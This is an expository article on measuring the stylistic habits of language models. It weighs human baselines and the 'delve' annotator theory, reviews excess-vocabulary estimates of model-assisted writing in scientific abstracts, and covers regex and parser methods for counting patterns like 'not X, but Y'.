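Human writers also differ in skill, so a model's writing can look varied compared with one group's and repetitive compared with another's. Mizumoto, Yasuda and Tamura (2024) compared GPT-3.5's essays with those written on the same prompt by students learning English as a foreign language. According to the summary in *llm style*, the model's essays had more varied vocabulary, more nominalisations and far fewer errors. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, however, found fewer distinct trigrams in generated prose than in human prose. These results are compatible because the studies used different measures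 and texts, but a reader who saw only the first would have little reason to suspect that models have a problem with repetition.

The students also used more modal verbs, such as "might", than the model, and more discourse markers, the words that show how an argument is organized. The model could be avoiding those words, or the difference could equally come from a habit of learners, who may rely on a small stock of connectives. A comparison with only one group of people can't distinguish the two explanations.

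The choice of writers for the baseline depends on its purpose. A teacher who wants to know whether a class's essays have changed needs earlier essays by similar students. Student essays would set far too low a standard for a publisher checking whether a model's prose is good enough to appear alongside edited work.

### The dispute over "delve"

The best-known argument about dialect began in April 2024, when the investor Paul Graham wrote that a cold pitch he had received used the word "delve". Many who objected were from Nigeria. *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) explains that a heightened register is more ordinary in Nigerian English and that "delve" is not an unusual word there. One reply collected by the Nigerian outlet TheCable called the word "normal regular parlance".

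The journalist Alex Hern connected this with how companies train models. As Willison summarises the theory in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, companies such as OpenAI often hire annotators in countries like Nigeria, where English is excellent and wages are low. If "delve" sounds right to the annotators when they compare answers, preference training teaches the model to use it.

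The theory could hold even if Nigerians don't use the word constantly, because training can turn a slight but consistent preference for educated-sounding answers into a strong habit. *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) gives some basis for expecting that preference, citing research that describes formal English as a mark of learning in Nigeria, where most people acquire the language at school.

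Chooi tested the theory by comparing two generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Between the two releases, in March 2024, the data company Scale AI's annotation platform, Remotasks, cut off workers in Nigeria. Meta probably used Scale AI's services, though this is an inference. If so, Nigerian annotators may have helped train Llama 2 but probably had no part in Llama 3.1.

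The test compares the bigrams in each model's answers with those in a Nigerian and a US corpus, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

$$d(P,Q)=\sqrt{\frac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

Here $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of bigram *i* in the two bodies of text and $M_i$ is their average. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no bigram in common.

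| Model | Distance from Nigerian corpus | Distance from US corpus | US minus Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, tuned | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The last column rises with tuning for Llama 2 and falls for Llama 3.1, which fits the theory. Tuned Llama 2 also used "it is" more than "it's", as formal Nigerian English does, while tuning moved Llama 3.1 toward "it's".

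The evidence is weaker than it first appears. Tuning moved Llama 2 away from both corpora, though less far from the Nigerian one. The base models were already closer to the Nigerian corpus before any annotator had influenced them, although Chooi describes their training text as mostly US English. That suggests the two corpora differ in more than dialect. The bigrams that distinguish the US corpus include "I was", "do you" and "and then", which sound like stories and conversation, while those that distinguish the Nigerian corpus include "such as" and "should be", which sound like exposition. Chooi acknowledges that a difference in content could explain the result. The two model generations may also have had different fine-tuning data.

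Chooi found 5 bigrams containing "delve" among 400,782 in the Nigerian corpus (12.5 per million) and 22 among 7,004,385 in the US corpus (3.1 per million). This fourfold gap has a log-likelihood score of about 5.7, above the usual significance threshold of 3.84. But a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to two bigrams, so the five may represent only about three uses. Halving all the counts to allow for this halves the score to 2.9, below the threshold. The claim that Nigerians use "delve" more than Americans do is reasonable, but these counts barely support it.

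The model counts are even weaker evidence for the annotator theory. Tuned Llama 3.1, which probably had no Nigerian annotators, used "delve" 49 times per million, compared with 31 for tuned Llama 2. Tuning increased the word's use more in Llama 2, eightfold compared with sixfold, but those factors are based on counts of only one and two in the base models. Chooi draws no conclusion, and Juzek and Ward, in *Why Does ChatGPT “Delve” So Much?*, treat the cause of such overuse as an open puzzle.

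A better test would compare Kenyan and Philippine English, because the Remotasks closure also affected Kenya but not the Philippines, and both countries have their own corpora of English. If a similar shift appeared in Kenyan English but not in Philippine English, it would be much harder to explain by the content of one corpus. So far, the claim that annotators put "delve" into language models is plausible but unproven.

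### One count, two baselines

Whatever its origin, the word shows how far a verdict can depend on the baseline. Tuned Llama 2 produced 7 "delve" bigrams among 223,695, or 31.3 per million. The same count gives these results:

| | US baseline | Nigerian baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Human frequency per million | 3.1 | 12.5 |
| Over-representation ratio | 10 | 2.5 |
| Log-likelihood | 18.0 | 2.5 |

"Delve" is a clear tic when compared with the US corpus, even if the counts are halved. Compared with the Nigerian corpus, its score is below the 3.84 threshold, so the difference could easily be chance. This is partly because the Nigerian corpus is smaller. If it were as large as the US one and its frequency of "delve" stayed the same, the score would be 4.3, just above the threshold. A model can look normal against a small baseline only because there is too little data to detect a difference.

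The right corpus depends on the question. The US figures help judge whether American readers will find Llama 2 repetitive, but not whether a person in Lagos wrote a particular email. "Delve" is four times as frequent in the Nigerian corpus as in the US one, so a list of tics based on US or British text may include words that Nigerian writers ordinarily use.

Some machine-writing detectors rely on how closely a text resembles model output, and Chooi warns that they may wrongly flag writers whose English resembles that of the annotators. One of the replies in TheCable describes foreign students whose teachers already suspect them of cheating, and who could now be accused of using ChatGPT because they write "delve" or "unlock".

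### What to report about a baseline

A study that publishes a ratio should give enough detail for readers to see what the baseline favours. The most important details are where the human texts came from, when they were written and how much each genre contributes. The study should also give the writers' countries and their experience with the language, if known. It should report corpus sizes and raw counts beside the ratios, because a rate of 7 per million is based on 7 occurrences in a million-word corpus but 7,000 in a billion-word one.

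A study should document its model outputs as carefully as its human baseline, reporting the exact prompt, the temperature and length limits, the cleaning rules and the number of texts lost to refusals.

It also helps to report how much human writing varies, because a gap between model and human text that looks large may be no larger than the usual difference between two passages of human text. The *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) measures how far a model's continuation departs from the human one on several dimensions of style, then scales the average departure by the standard error of the differences between two consecutive passages of human text.

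Adding a second baseline takes little extra work once the model outputs exist, because only the human counts have to change. A phrase that is overused relative to both baselines is a much safer candidate for suppression than one like "delve" in Llama 2, where whether it counts as overused depends on which country's writing is the baseline.

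## Excess vocabulary in scientific papers

An over-representation ratio needs a sample of generated text and depends on which models and prompts produced that sample. This is a serious weakness when measuring how far language models have changed published writing, because nobody knows exactly which models scientists use or what they ask them to do. The excess-vocabulary method needs no generated text. It forecasts how often each word would have appeared in a given year's papers if the pre-ChatGPT trend had continued, and compares the forecast with the word's actual frequency.

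Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, adapted their method from studies of excess deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic, which compared deaths with the number expected from earlier years. They applied it to word use in 15.1 million English PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024. Their human baseline is the same literature from a few years earlier, which avoids most of the genre and dialect problems that affect other baselines.

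### Gap and ratio

The method tracks each word's incidence in a year's abstracts. If *q* is that share, the forecast for 2024 is

$$p_{\text{human}}=q_{2022}+2\max(q_{2022}-q_{2021},\,0)$$

A word that appeared in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.1% in 2022 has a forecast of 1.3% for 2024. If a word was becoming less common, its forecast stays at the 2022 level, which makes any later excess smaller than it would be if the forecast continued the decline. Kobak and colleagues left 2023 data out of the forecast because language models could already have affected that year's abstracts.

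They then compared the observed share with the forecast in two ways, as a gap and as a ratio:

$$\delta=q-p_{\text{human}},\qquad r=\frac{q}{p_{\text{human}}}$$

The reported ratio for "delves" is 28.0, and the reported gap for "potential" is 5.2 percentage points. The gap for "delves" and the ratio for "potential" depend on each word's forecast frequency. The table uses invented forecasts of 0.01% for "delves" and 20% for "potential" to show roughly how the two words compare.

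| Word | Forecast (invented) | Observed | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "delves" | 0.01% | 0.28% | 0.27 points | 28.0 |
| "potential" | 20% | 25.2% | 5.2 points | 1.26 |

As with over-representation ratios, "delves" is far ahead by ratio because its denominator is tiny. "Potential" ranks far higher by gap because a common word can spread to many more abstracts, so the gap is more useful for estimating how many abstracts have changed.

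### Style words and pandemic words

Scientific vocabulary changes every year, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same comparison for each year from 2013. The ratio was 9.9 for "ebola" in 2015 and 40.4 for "zika" in 2017, which was higher than the ratio for "delves". Between 2013 and 2019, no word had a gap above one percentage point. During the pandemic, the largest gaps reached 6 points, slightly more than the gap for "potential" in 2024.

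A large ratio or gap for one word is therefore weak evidence of language model use. The stronger evidence is how many words rose in 2024 and which ones. The researchers set thresholds for the gap and ratio that few words had crossed before the pandemic. In 2021, at the pandemic's peak, 190 words crossed them, compared with 454 in 2024.

They also labelled all 900 words that had crossed the thresholds in any year as content words, such as "masks", or style words, such as "intricate", without seeing which year each word came from. Almost all the pandemic words were content words, while 379 of the 2024 words were style words, and two thirds of those were verbs. A new disease explains why thousands of papers would start mentioning remdesivir, but no change of subject explains a rise in "showcasing". A change in fashion could explain that, but no earlier year had a comparable shift in style.

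### From excess words to a share of papers

If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than forecast, and language models are the only cause of the increase, then at least 5.2% of abstracts must have been written or edited with a model. The true share could be much higher, because a model can rewrite an abstract without using the word.

Kobak and colleagues raised this lower bound by counting abstracts that contained at least one word from a set. A set of 291 rarer style words gave a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate set of ten common words, including "across", "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4. They averaged the two gaps to get a lower bound of 13.5% of 2024 abstracts, or at least 200,000 papers a year. By comparison, four words that would appear in almost any abstract about COVID-19 had a combined gap of 6.9 points in 2021.

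### A tighter bound

The gap misses every model-assisted abstract that would have contained a marker word anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*, correct for this. Let β be the share of papers written with some help from a model, and let $p_{\text{LLM}}$ be the share of those papers that contain the word. The observed share is then a mixture:

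$$q=(1-\beta)\,p_{\text{human}}+\beta\,p_{\text{LLM}}$$

Subtracting $p_{\text{human}}$ from both sides gives $q-p_{\text{human}}=\beta\,(p_{\text{LLM}}-p_{\text{human}})$, so

$$\beta=\frac{q-p_{\text{human}}}{p_{\text{LLM}}-p_{\text{human}}}$$

Nobody can observe $p_{\text{LLM}}$ directly, but it can't exceed 1. Setting it to 1 makes the denominator as large as possible and therefore gives the smallest possible β:

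$$\beta\ \ge\ \frac{q-p_{\text{human}}}{1-p_{\text{human}}}\ \ge\ q-p_{\text{human}}$$

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, 17 percentage points above the forecast of 33%. A model could have added the word only to the 67% of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it. Dividing 17 by 67 gives about 0.25, so at least a quarter of abstracts were written with a model's help.

### Pooling marker words

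The bound would equal the true share if every model-assisted paper contained the word. No single word appears that consistently, but a model-assisted paper is quite likely to contain at least one of a large set of markers. Holzwarth and colleagues sorted the 379 style words of 2024 by frequency and tried sets that included progressively more common words. For abstracts in December 2025, the 200 rarest words gave a bound of 11%, while the set they chose gave 68%.

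Adding words to a set eventually makes the estimate unstable, because nearly every human-written paper then contains at least one of them. Suppose the forecast is that 95% of papers will contain a word from the set, and 98% do. The share of papers without any of the words is then 2% instead of 5%, which gives an estimate of 60%. With a forecast of 96%, the estimate would be 50%, and with a forecast of 94%, it would be 67%. Holzwarth and colleagues discarded sets whose standard error was above 2.5 percentage points and used the highest bound among the rest.

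They treat this figure as an estimate of β, reasoning that $p_{\text{LLM}}$ must be close to 1 for the chosen set. The estimate may still be too low. In the example above, if 99% of model-assisted papers contained a marker, the true β would be 0.03/0.04, or 75%, instead of 60%.

They checked the procedure on simulated data, with 100,000 documents per year and 500 marker words, each 1.5 to 6 times as frequent in model-assisted documents. The procedure recovered the true β to within 2 percentage points, whatever its value, while the plain gap was much too low. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but the simulation used accurate human frequencies, so it didn't test the forecast. It also assigned model help to documents at random, so it didn't allow for differences between authors who use models and those who don't.

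### Full papers and their sections

Holzwarth and colleagues applied the method to the full texts of 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers from PubMed Central. Because a word is more likely to appear in a longer text, they also took a random 255-word passage, about the length of an abstract, from each section.

| Part of the paper | Whole text, December 2025 | 255-word passage, December 2025 |
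|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 89% | 40% |

The full-paper estimate of 89% counts every paper in which a model left a detectable trace anywhere in the text, so it is not the share of the biomedical literature that models wrote. A random passage from the full text has such a trace only 40% of the time. Passages from the Discussion are about twice as likely to show signs of model use as passages from the Methods, perhaps because authors want more help making an argument than describing a procedure.

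The new method also explains most of the difference from the earlier figure of 13.5%. For 2024, it gives 31% for abstracts and 52% for full papers, although the papers come from a different database.

### Countries

For full papers in 2025, the estimate was highest in South Korea, at 0.85, and lowest in the UK, at 0.28. The UK figure has a standard error of 0.07, partly because 91% of British papers already contained at least one of the chosen markers in 2022, which left few papers where a model could add the first one.

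At least one word from the same set appeared in 92% of 2022 papers from countries where most people are native English speakers and in 79% of papers from other countries. By 2025, the figures were 96% and 95%. Some convergence was inevitable because neither share can exceed 100%, but the shares of papers with none of these words also became much more similar, going from 8% and 21% to 4% and 5%. Model use appears to have removed most of a long-standing difference in vocabulary.

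These figures also suggest that the formula does not always give a true lower bound. It assumes that papers written with a model's help would otherwise have contained marker words as often as other papers. But model use seems to be highest in countries where authors used those words least. A model-assisted paper from one of these countries is more likely to gain its first marker word than the formula assumes, so the formula overestimates how many model-assisted papers are needed to explain the excess. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 0.37 for the native-English countries and 0.72 for the rest, which average 0.61 when weighted by number of papers. Their estimate for the whole collection with the same words is 0.68. The 0.61 is approximate because the weights include papers from earlier years.

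### Korean word endings

These studies treat each string of letters between spaces as a word, so they count "delve", "delves" and "delving" separately. This does little harm in English, where verbs have few forms. A Korean verb has far more, because endings for tense, politeness and the link to the next clause attach directly to it. If a verb's use rose by 16 percentage points and the rise were spread evenly over eight forms, each form would rise by about 2 points.

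According to Lee's *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), an earlier study by Koo, Kim and Kim counted inflected forms separately and found only modest increases in Korean abstracts up to 2024. Lee used software to reduce each form to its dictionary entry and extended the data to August 2026, for a total of 398,296 abstracts. *Sisahada*, "to suggest", appeared in 21.4% of the 2026 abstracts, against a forecast of 5.3%, which is a gap of 16.1 points and a ratio of 4.0. The plainer verb *araboda*, "to look into", fell to 1.3%, against a forecast of 5.7%.

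Combining word forms probably accounts for only part of the larger effect. Lee found no excess in Korean abstracts in 2023 and a clear rise only from late 2024, so the earlier study's data ended just as the change began. The English abstracts of the same articles had started to change in 2023.

Lee also pooled 47 style words, choosing them from half of the journals and measuring them in the other half. At least one appeared in 60.1% of the 2026 abstracts, compared with a forecast of 27.0%, a gap of 33.0 points after rounding. Holzwarth and colleagues' tighter formula, used with a larger selection of words, gives 72.1%.

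Korean suffixes also affect which words count as style. Korean forms "structural" by adding a suffix to "structure", and Lee's software treated the two as separate words. Without that rule, the rise in "structural" appeared as a rise in the noun "structure", which Lee's method would class as content. When Lee kept only the words that three language models all labelled as style, the pooled gap fell from 33.0 to 14.7 points. But comparing each 2026 abstract with the most similar older one from the same journal left a gap of 34.1 points, so a change in research topics is unlikely to explain most of the rise.

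Vietnamese has the opposite problem, because its spaces separate syllables and one word can contain several spaces. Lee used software to join the syllables and found that a verb for "emphasize" appeared 11.3 times as often as forecast in 2025, with a gap of 3.7 points. But the same method produced a false gap of 9.1 points for another expression in 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any real effect. Lee therefore gives no estimate of model use in Vietnamese.

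Some evidence suggests that similar words are becoming more common across languages. Lee describes a study in which Juzek compared GPT-4.1's continuations with human news writing in 34 languages. The model overused a verb meaning something like "emphasize" in 24 of them. In published news, words associated with AI became more common in 26 languages but fell relative to ordinary words in six, including Korean. Juzek attributed the Korean result to changes in the mix of news texts in the collection.

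### Estimates that use generated text

The main alternative to the excess-vocabulary method estimates $p_{\text{LLM}}$ instead of setting it to 1. Researchers have a model write or revise papers, measure the word frequencies in its output, and find the mixture of human and generated text that best fits the published papers. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of approach to 1,121,912 papers and preprints from January 2020 to September 2024.

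If the generated sample represents what scientists do, this gives an estimate of the share instead of a lower bound, but the estimate depends heavily on the sample. With the gap of 0.17 for "these", the estimated share of published abstracts that had help would be 30% if the model used the word in 90% of its abstracts, and 63% if it used the word in 60%.

The same problem appears in real estimates. For computer science abstracts from early 2024, Liang's group estimated that 18% showed model use, while Geng and Trotta estimated 35%. Holzwarth and colleagues attribute the difference to the choice of prompts and models. Lee points out that Geng and Trotta's figure relies on one model's response to one revision prompt. A prompt that adds fewer marker words will give a higher estimate, because more papers must have been revised by a model to produce the same excess.

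To test this directly, Lee had several models write Korean abstracts in different ways, then calculated what share of the 2026 abstracts would account for the observed excess.

| How the model produced the abstract | Share containing one of the 47 markers | Implied share of 2026 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Polished a real abstract from 2019 | 26–35% | Above 100% or impossible to calculate |
| Rewrote a real abstract from 2019 | 40–48% | Above 100% |
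| Wrote from a title: Claude Sonnet 5 | 61% | 97% |
| Wrote from a title: GPT-5.6 Luna | 68% | 81% |
| Wrote from a title: EXAONE 3.5 | 70% | 77% |

The ranges around the last three estimates are wide because each uses at most 100 generated abstracts, and the upper ends all exceed 100%. The impossible results for polishing and rewriting mean that those prompts alone can't explain the change in Korean abstracts. Scientists could be asking for heavier rewriting, or using models that favour the markers more strongly. Causes other than direct model use may also contribute. "Structural" appeared in 15% of real 2026 abstracts but in at most 6% of those any model produced under any prompt.

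The experiment also shows that an estimate reveals little about what a model contributed. Before polishing, 24% of the 2019 abstracts contained a marker, so the method often could not detect the polishing. When polishing does add a marker, the paper counts as much as one that a model drafted entirely.

### How far the forecast can be trusted

All of these methods require an estimate of how people would have written without language models. Holzwarth and colleagues fitted a straight line to word frequencies from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to the end of 2025. They acknowledge that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with every year.

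Lee tested such forecasts on years before ChatGPT, when the correct estimate was zero. The largest false gap for a single style word was 6.3 points, in a test that forecast 2022 from only 2017 and 2018. The largest single-word gap was much smaller in most other tests, and the false gap for a pooled set of words never exceeded 2.9 points. An error of that size is small compared with the Korean gap of 33.0 points.

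An error in the forecast matters more in the tighter formula. In the word set that Holzwarth and colleagues used to compare countries, 95% of all 2025 papers contained a marker, and the estimate of 0.68 implies a forecast of about 84%. If that forecast were off by 3 points either way, the estimate would fall between about 0.60 and 0.73. That would still be a majority of papers, but the second digit of the estimate is unreliable.

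A straight-line projection also doesn't account for authors who pick up marker words from reading model output. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) examined 22.1 million words of unscripted speech from science and technology podcasts and found a moderate rise in such words after 2022, but no significant trend in their synonyms. People who start saying these words presumably write them too. Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be much smaller and slower than that of direct model use, but their method can't separate the two.

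The tendency of marker words to appear together gives some support to the view that researchers used models directly. Kousha and Thelwall, whose abstract appears in infoDOCKET's *How Much Are LLMs Changing the Language of Academic Papers After ChatGPT* (2025), found that the correlation between "underscore" and "pivotal" occurring in the same papers rose from 0.032 in 2022 to 0.449 in 2024. One would expect this if a model had rewritten some papers but not others, and it would be less likely if authors were picking up words one at a time. Lee found that a common plain verb was rarer in Korean abstracts containing the rising words (7.3%) than in other Korean abstracts (12.7%), though there had been almost no difference in 2019. An author who had adopted the whole style could still produce both patterns without using a model.

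Other changes make the estimates too low. Some authors deliberately avoid well-known markers such as "delve", and newer models overuse different words. Lee tracked 33 well-known markers in the English abstracts of Korean articles. The share containing at least one rose from 10% before 2023 to 41% in 2025, then fell to 32% in 2026, while newer markers continued to rise. The old list alone might therefore wrongly suggest that scientists were using language models less. The 379 words that Holzwarth and colleagues used come from 2024 abstracts, so their list will become outdated too.

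Surveys provide a partial check on these estimates. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents used models for writing assistance, close to their own estimate of 77% of full papers that year. But the survey had only a few hundred respondents, not all of them academics. It also counted people instead of papers, and a paper counts as model-assisted even if only one of its authors used a model.

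Topaz and Bahl make a more general objection in *Lexical change is not a calibrated measure of LLM prevalence or its determinants*. As Lee summarises it, a change in vocabulary does not directly measure how many authors use models, and researchers should not use it to explain who uses them or why. Lee responds by measuring the false excess in earlier years and calling the results conditional lower bounds. That deals with errors in the forecast, but calibration would also require a sample of real papers whose authors had recorded how they used models.

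The objection about who uses models and why is especially important for comparisons between countries and journals. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native English speakers may use models as often as non-native speakers but be better at noticing and removing unnatural words. They also found a lower bound of 7% for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* combined, compared with 21% for journals from the publisher MDPI. Authors in the three prestigious journals may use models less, but their papers also tend to take longer to review, so a paper published there in 2024 is more likely to have been written before its authors started using a model.

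## Counting sentence patterns and punctuation

Sentence patterns are harder to count than a word like "delve" because their wording changes. For example, "It wasn't a house. It was a warning" and "This isn't a course. It's a journey" follow the same pattern but share only function words. Removing stop words before counting n-grams leaves "house warning" and "course journey", which have no words in common.

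To count sentence patterns, researchers search for a pattern's fixed words and punctuation, analyse the grammar of each sentence, or replace every word with its part of speech and count the sequences that recur.

### Regular expressions

A regular expression describes a set of strings, such as "not", then up to 100 characters of anything, then a full stop and "it". Paech and colleagues use five of them for the "not X, but Y" family. Roughly, the expressions match:

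- a contraction such as "didn't", or "not just", "not only", "not merely" or "not because", then a new clause that starts with "it", "they" or "you" and a word of at least four letters
- "not" or a contraction, then a dash and another word
- "not", "isn't" or "wasn't", then a new clause that starts with "it was", "that's" or similar
- "no longer", then a new clause that starts with "it is" or similar
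- "not", "isn't" or "wasn't", then "but"

These patterns correctly match "It wasn't a house. It was a warning", but they also match "The key wasn't in the drawer. It was raining", which contains no contrast. They miss "It's not a bug, it's a feature" because none of them allows a comma before "it's".

The expression for contractions is so loose that it needs a long list of exceptions. It rejects a match if the word after the pronoun is an adverb ending in "-ly" or one of more than 30 listed words. The list includes "watched" but not "walked", so the expression skips "She didn't answer. They watched the rain" but matches "She didn't answer. They walked to the car". Each exception probably fixes a false match that somebody noticed, but no list can cover every English verb. The exceptions also make the expression miss clear cases of the tic, such as "You don't just read it. You remember it",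 because "remember" is on the list.

With these expressions, Paech and colleagues found the pattern up to 6.3 times as often in some models' output as in human writing. But the ratio is based on all matches, including false positives in both the models' output and the human writing.

### Checking matches against hand labels

A matcher's precision is the share of its matches that are real instances, and its recall is the share of real instances that it finds. Estimating precision takes fairly little work, because someone only has to label a sample of matches. Estimating recall requires someone to read passages chosen without the matcher's help and mark every instance. If a pattern occurs twice in 10,000 words, finding 50 instances means reading about 250,000 words, which is probably why studies often don't estimate recall.

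With *M* matches, precision *P* and recall *R*, the true number of instances is *MP*/*R*. The true over-representation ratio is therefore

$$\rho_{\text{true}}=\rho_{\text{measured}}\times\frac{P_{\text{model}}}{P_{\text{human}}}\times\frac{R_{\text{human}}}{R_{\text{model}}}$$

The errors cancel only if the matcher works equally well on both bodies of text, or if its errors happen to offset each other.

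Zamaraeva and colleagues searched NLP papers from 2019 and 2026 for "rather than" and related constructions, then had GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, judge 50 matches per pattern from each year. The last column of the table multiplies each rate by its precision before dividing.

| Pattern | Per 1,000 words, 2019 and 2026 | Precision, 2019 and 2026 | Raw ratio | Corrected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
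| rather than | 0.134 and 0.993 | 100% and 100% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| X, not Y | 0.049 and 0.201 | 38% and 94% | 4.1 | 10 |
| not X but Y | 0.097 and 0.126 | 58% and 84% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| not only X but Y | 0.079 and 0.119 | 100% and 98% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| instead of | 0.165 and 0.105 | 100% and 98% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| as opposed to | 0.025 and 0.007 | 100% and 100% | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The correction more than doubles the rise in "X, not Y". The 2019 text came from PDF files, where a comma before "not" often did not mark a contrast. When a person labelled 20 matches from each year, precision was 35% for 2019 and 75% for the later year, which gives a ratio of about 9. Even with 50 labels, the 2019 precision could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 52%. That puts the ratio between about 7 and 15, so "X, not Y" may not have risen faster than "rather than". Zamaraeva and colleagues did not estimate recall.

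Peng and colleagues found the Mandarin "not X, but Y" 2.5 to 9.2 times as often in the output of five commercial models as in human writing. Their matcher for model text requires a comma before the second half, while the one for human text also accepts versions without a comma or split across sentences. This difference should make the measured gap smaller than the real one. The human rate is also uncertain because it is based on 38 matches, five of which were quotations or remarks about the phrase itself.

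Paech and colleagues' expressions miss the comma form of the pattern, which also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose two models each use the pattern 100 times, one always with a full stop and the other with a comma half the time. The expressions would find 100 uses in the first and 50 in the second, although the models are equally repetitive. A new version of a model could also seem to have stopped using the pattern when only its punctuation had changed, and a ban based on these expressions could remove every match without affecting the comma form.

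False matches can also make a real difference look smaller. If one model uses a pattern four times per 1,000 words and another uses it once, two false matches per 1,000 words in each would raise the measured rates to six and three. The fourfold difference would then look twofold. A careful comparison therefore needs hand labels for every model in it.

### Epanorthosis

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) calls the tic by its classical name, epanorthosis, a figure of speech in which speakers return to what they have just said to strengthen, soften or retract it. Cicero used it against Catiline: "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." Boggia's matcher detects only "not X, but Y", "not only X but Y" and "Not X. Y", so it would miss Cicero's example.

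Boggia compared human texts in seven genres with short texts by three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). The prompts named a genre but never mentioned corrections or rhetoric. The human texts included Wikipedia articles, Conan Doyle's fiction, pre-2022 answers from Stack Exchange, Mill's *On Liberty* and speeches by presidents such as Lincoln. Boggia cut all the texts into passages of a few hundred words. To test each difference between the human and model texts, Boggia shuffled the human and model labels 5,000 times and checked how often a difference as large appeared by chance. The table's index is the over-representation ratio for each genre.

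| Genre | Human, per 10,000 words | Claude, per 10,000 words | Index | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedic | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
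| Promotional | no baseline | 26.4 | | |

Claude overused the figure in speeches and underused it in informal answers. The excess in speeches came from Sonnet (37) and Opus (46), while Haiku (15) matched the human rate. Claude also used fewer neutral connectives in speeches than people did, so a general overuse of connecting words does not explain the excess.

These results are tentative. Boggia ran seven tests, and neither of the two significant results would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple testing. The human speeches, essays and fiction date from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so part of the gap could come from changes in writing style since then. All three models also come from one developer.

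The matcher may be a bigger problem. Boggia and a second annotator labelled 206 Italian passages to check an Italian version of it. That version found 51 candidates, of which 23 were real, and missed 21 others, for a precision of 45% and a recall of 52%. Precision was 82% on model text but only 17% on human text, because people mostly used the same words for ordinary contrasts. The hand labels were also uncertain, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 before the annotators settled their disagreements, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

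Boggia did not validate the English matcher separately. If its precision were the same as the Italian one's, every index in the table would need multiplying by 0.82/0.17, or about 4.8, before any allowance for recall. The index would rise to about 11 for oratory, from 0.5 to 2.6 for fiction, and from 0.2 to 0.8 for informal answers, so the underuse would mostly disappear. This leaves the claim that Claude underuses the figure in doubt, though the adjusted indexes aren't better estimates, because the Italian numbers come from few matches and may not carry over to English.

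### Boggia's attempts to reduce it

Boggia then tried to reduce the figure in Italian, where the human rate was about 14 per 10,000 words for oratory and 12 for argument. Both rates come from few texts, and the one for argument comes from a single author.

Two of the attempts trained an adapter, a small set of removable weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. The training data paired emphatic passages with plain versions of the same content. DPO on 570 pairs taught the model to rank the training examples correctly, but the figure became more common in its writing. Supervised fine-tuning on the plain versions from 797 pairs almost eliminated it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The successful run also used more data and a larger adapter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

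| Method | Before, per 10,000 words | After, per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| DPO adapter | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning adapter | 75.4 | 1.7 |
| One-line instruction to Claude: oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction to Claude: argument | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| One-line instruction to Claude: promotional | 32.3 | 16.8 |
| Best of six outputs | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the draft | 59.9 | 0.0 |

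Boggia aimed to match the human rate in each genre, because some corrections are useful. By that standard, the fine-tuned adapter and the rewrite both remove too many corrections. The adapter's strength can be adjusted, and at three-quarters strength the rate for argument was 12.3, almost exactly the human rate. But the rate for oratory had already fallen to zero at half strength, and the rate for promotional text rose from 68.5 to 96.0 at quarter strength. Each figure comes from only 12 texts, so some of the unevenness may be noise.

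The instruction was for Claude to write affirmatively and avoid the pattern. Sonnet and Opus stopped using it, while Haiku's rate only halved, so the average across the three models came close to the human rate in oratory and argument. If the three models wrote similar amounts, Haiku still used the pattern about 50 times per 10,000 words in argument. The reduction in promotional text was too small to rule out chance (*p* = 0.43).

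The best of six outputs is the one with the fewest matches, so this selection favours any variant that the matcher misses. Boggia measured only the density of the figure in all these trials, and nobody formally checked whether the texts kept their meaning.

### Grammatical parsing

A parser works out the structure of a sentence, such as which word is the subject and what "not" applies to. A regular expression finds "rather than" almost perfectly but can't identify the two things being contrasted. Zamaraeva and colleagues used the parsing software spaCy to identify them. The word that "than" attaches to is the core of the preferred option, and the phrase after "than" is the rejected one.

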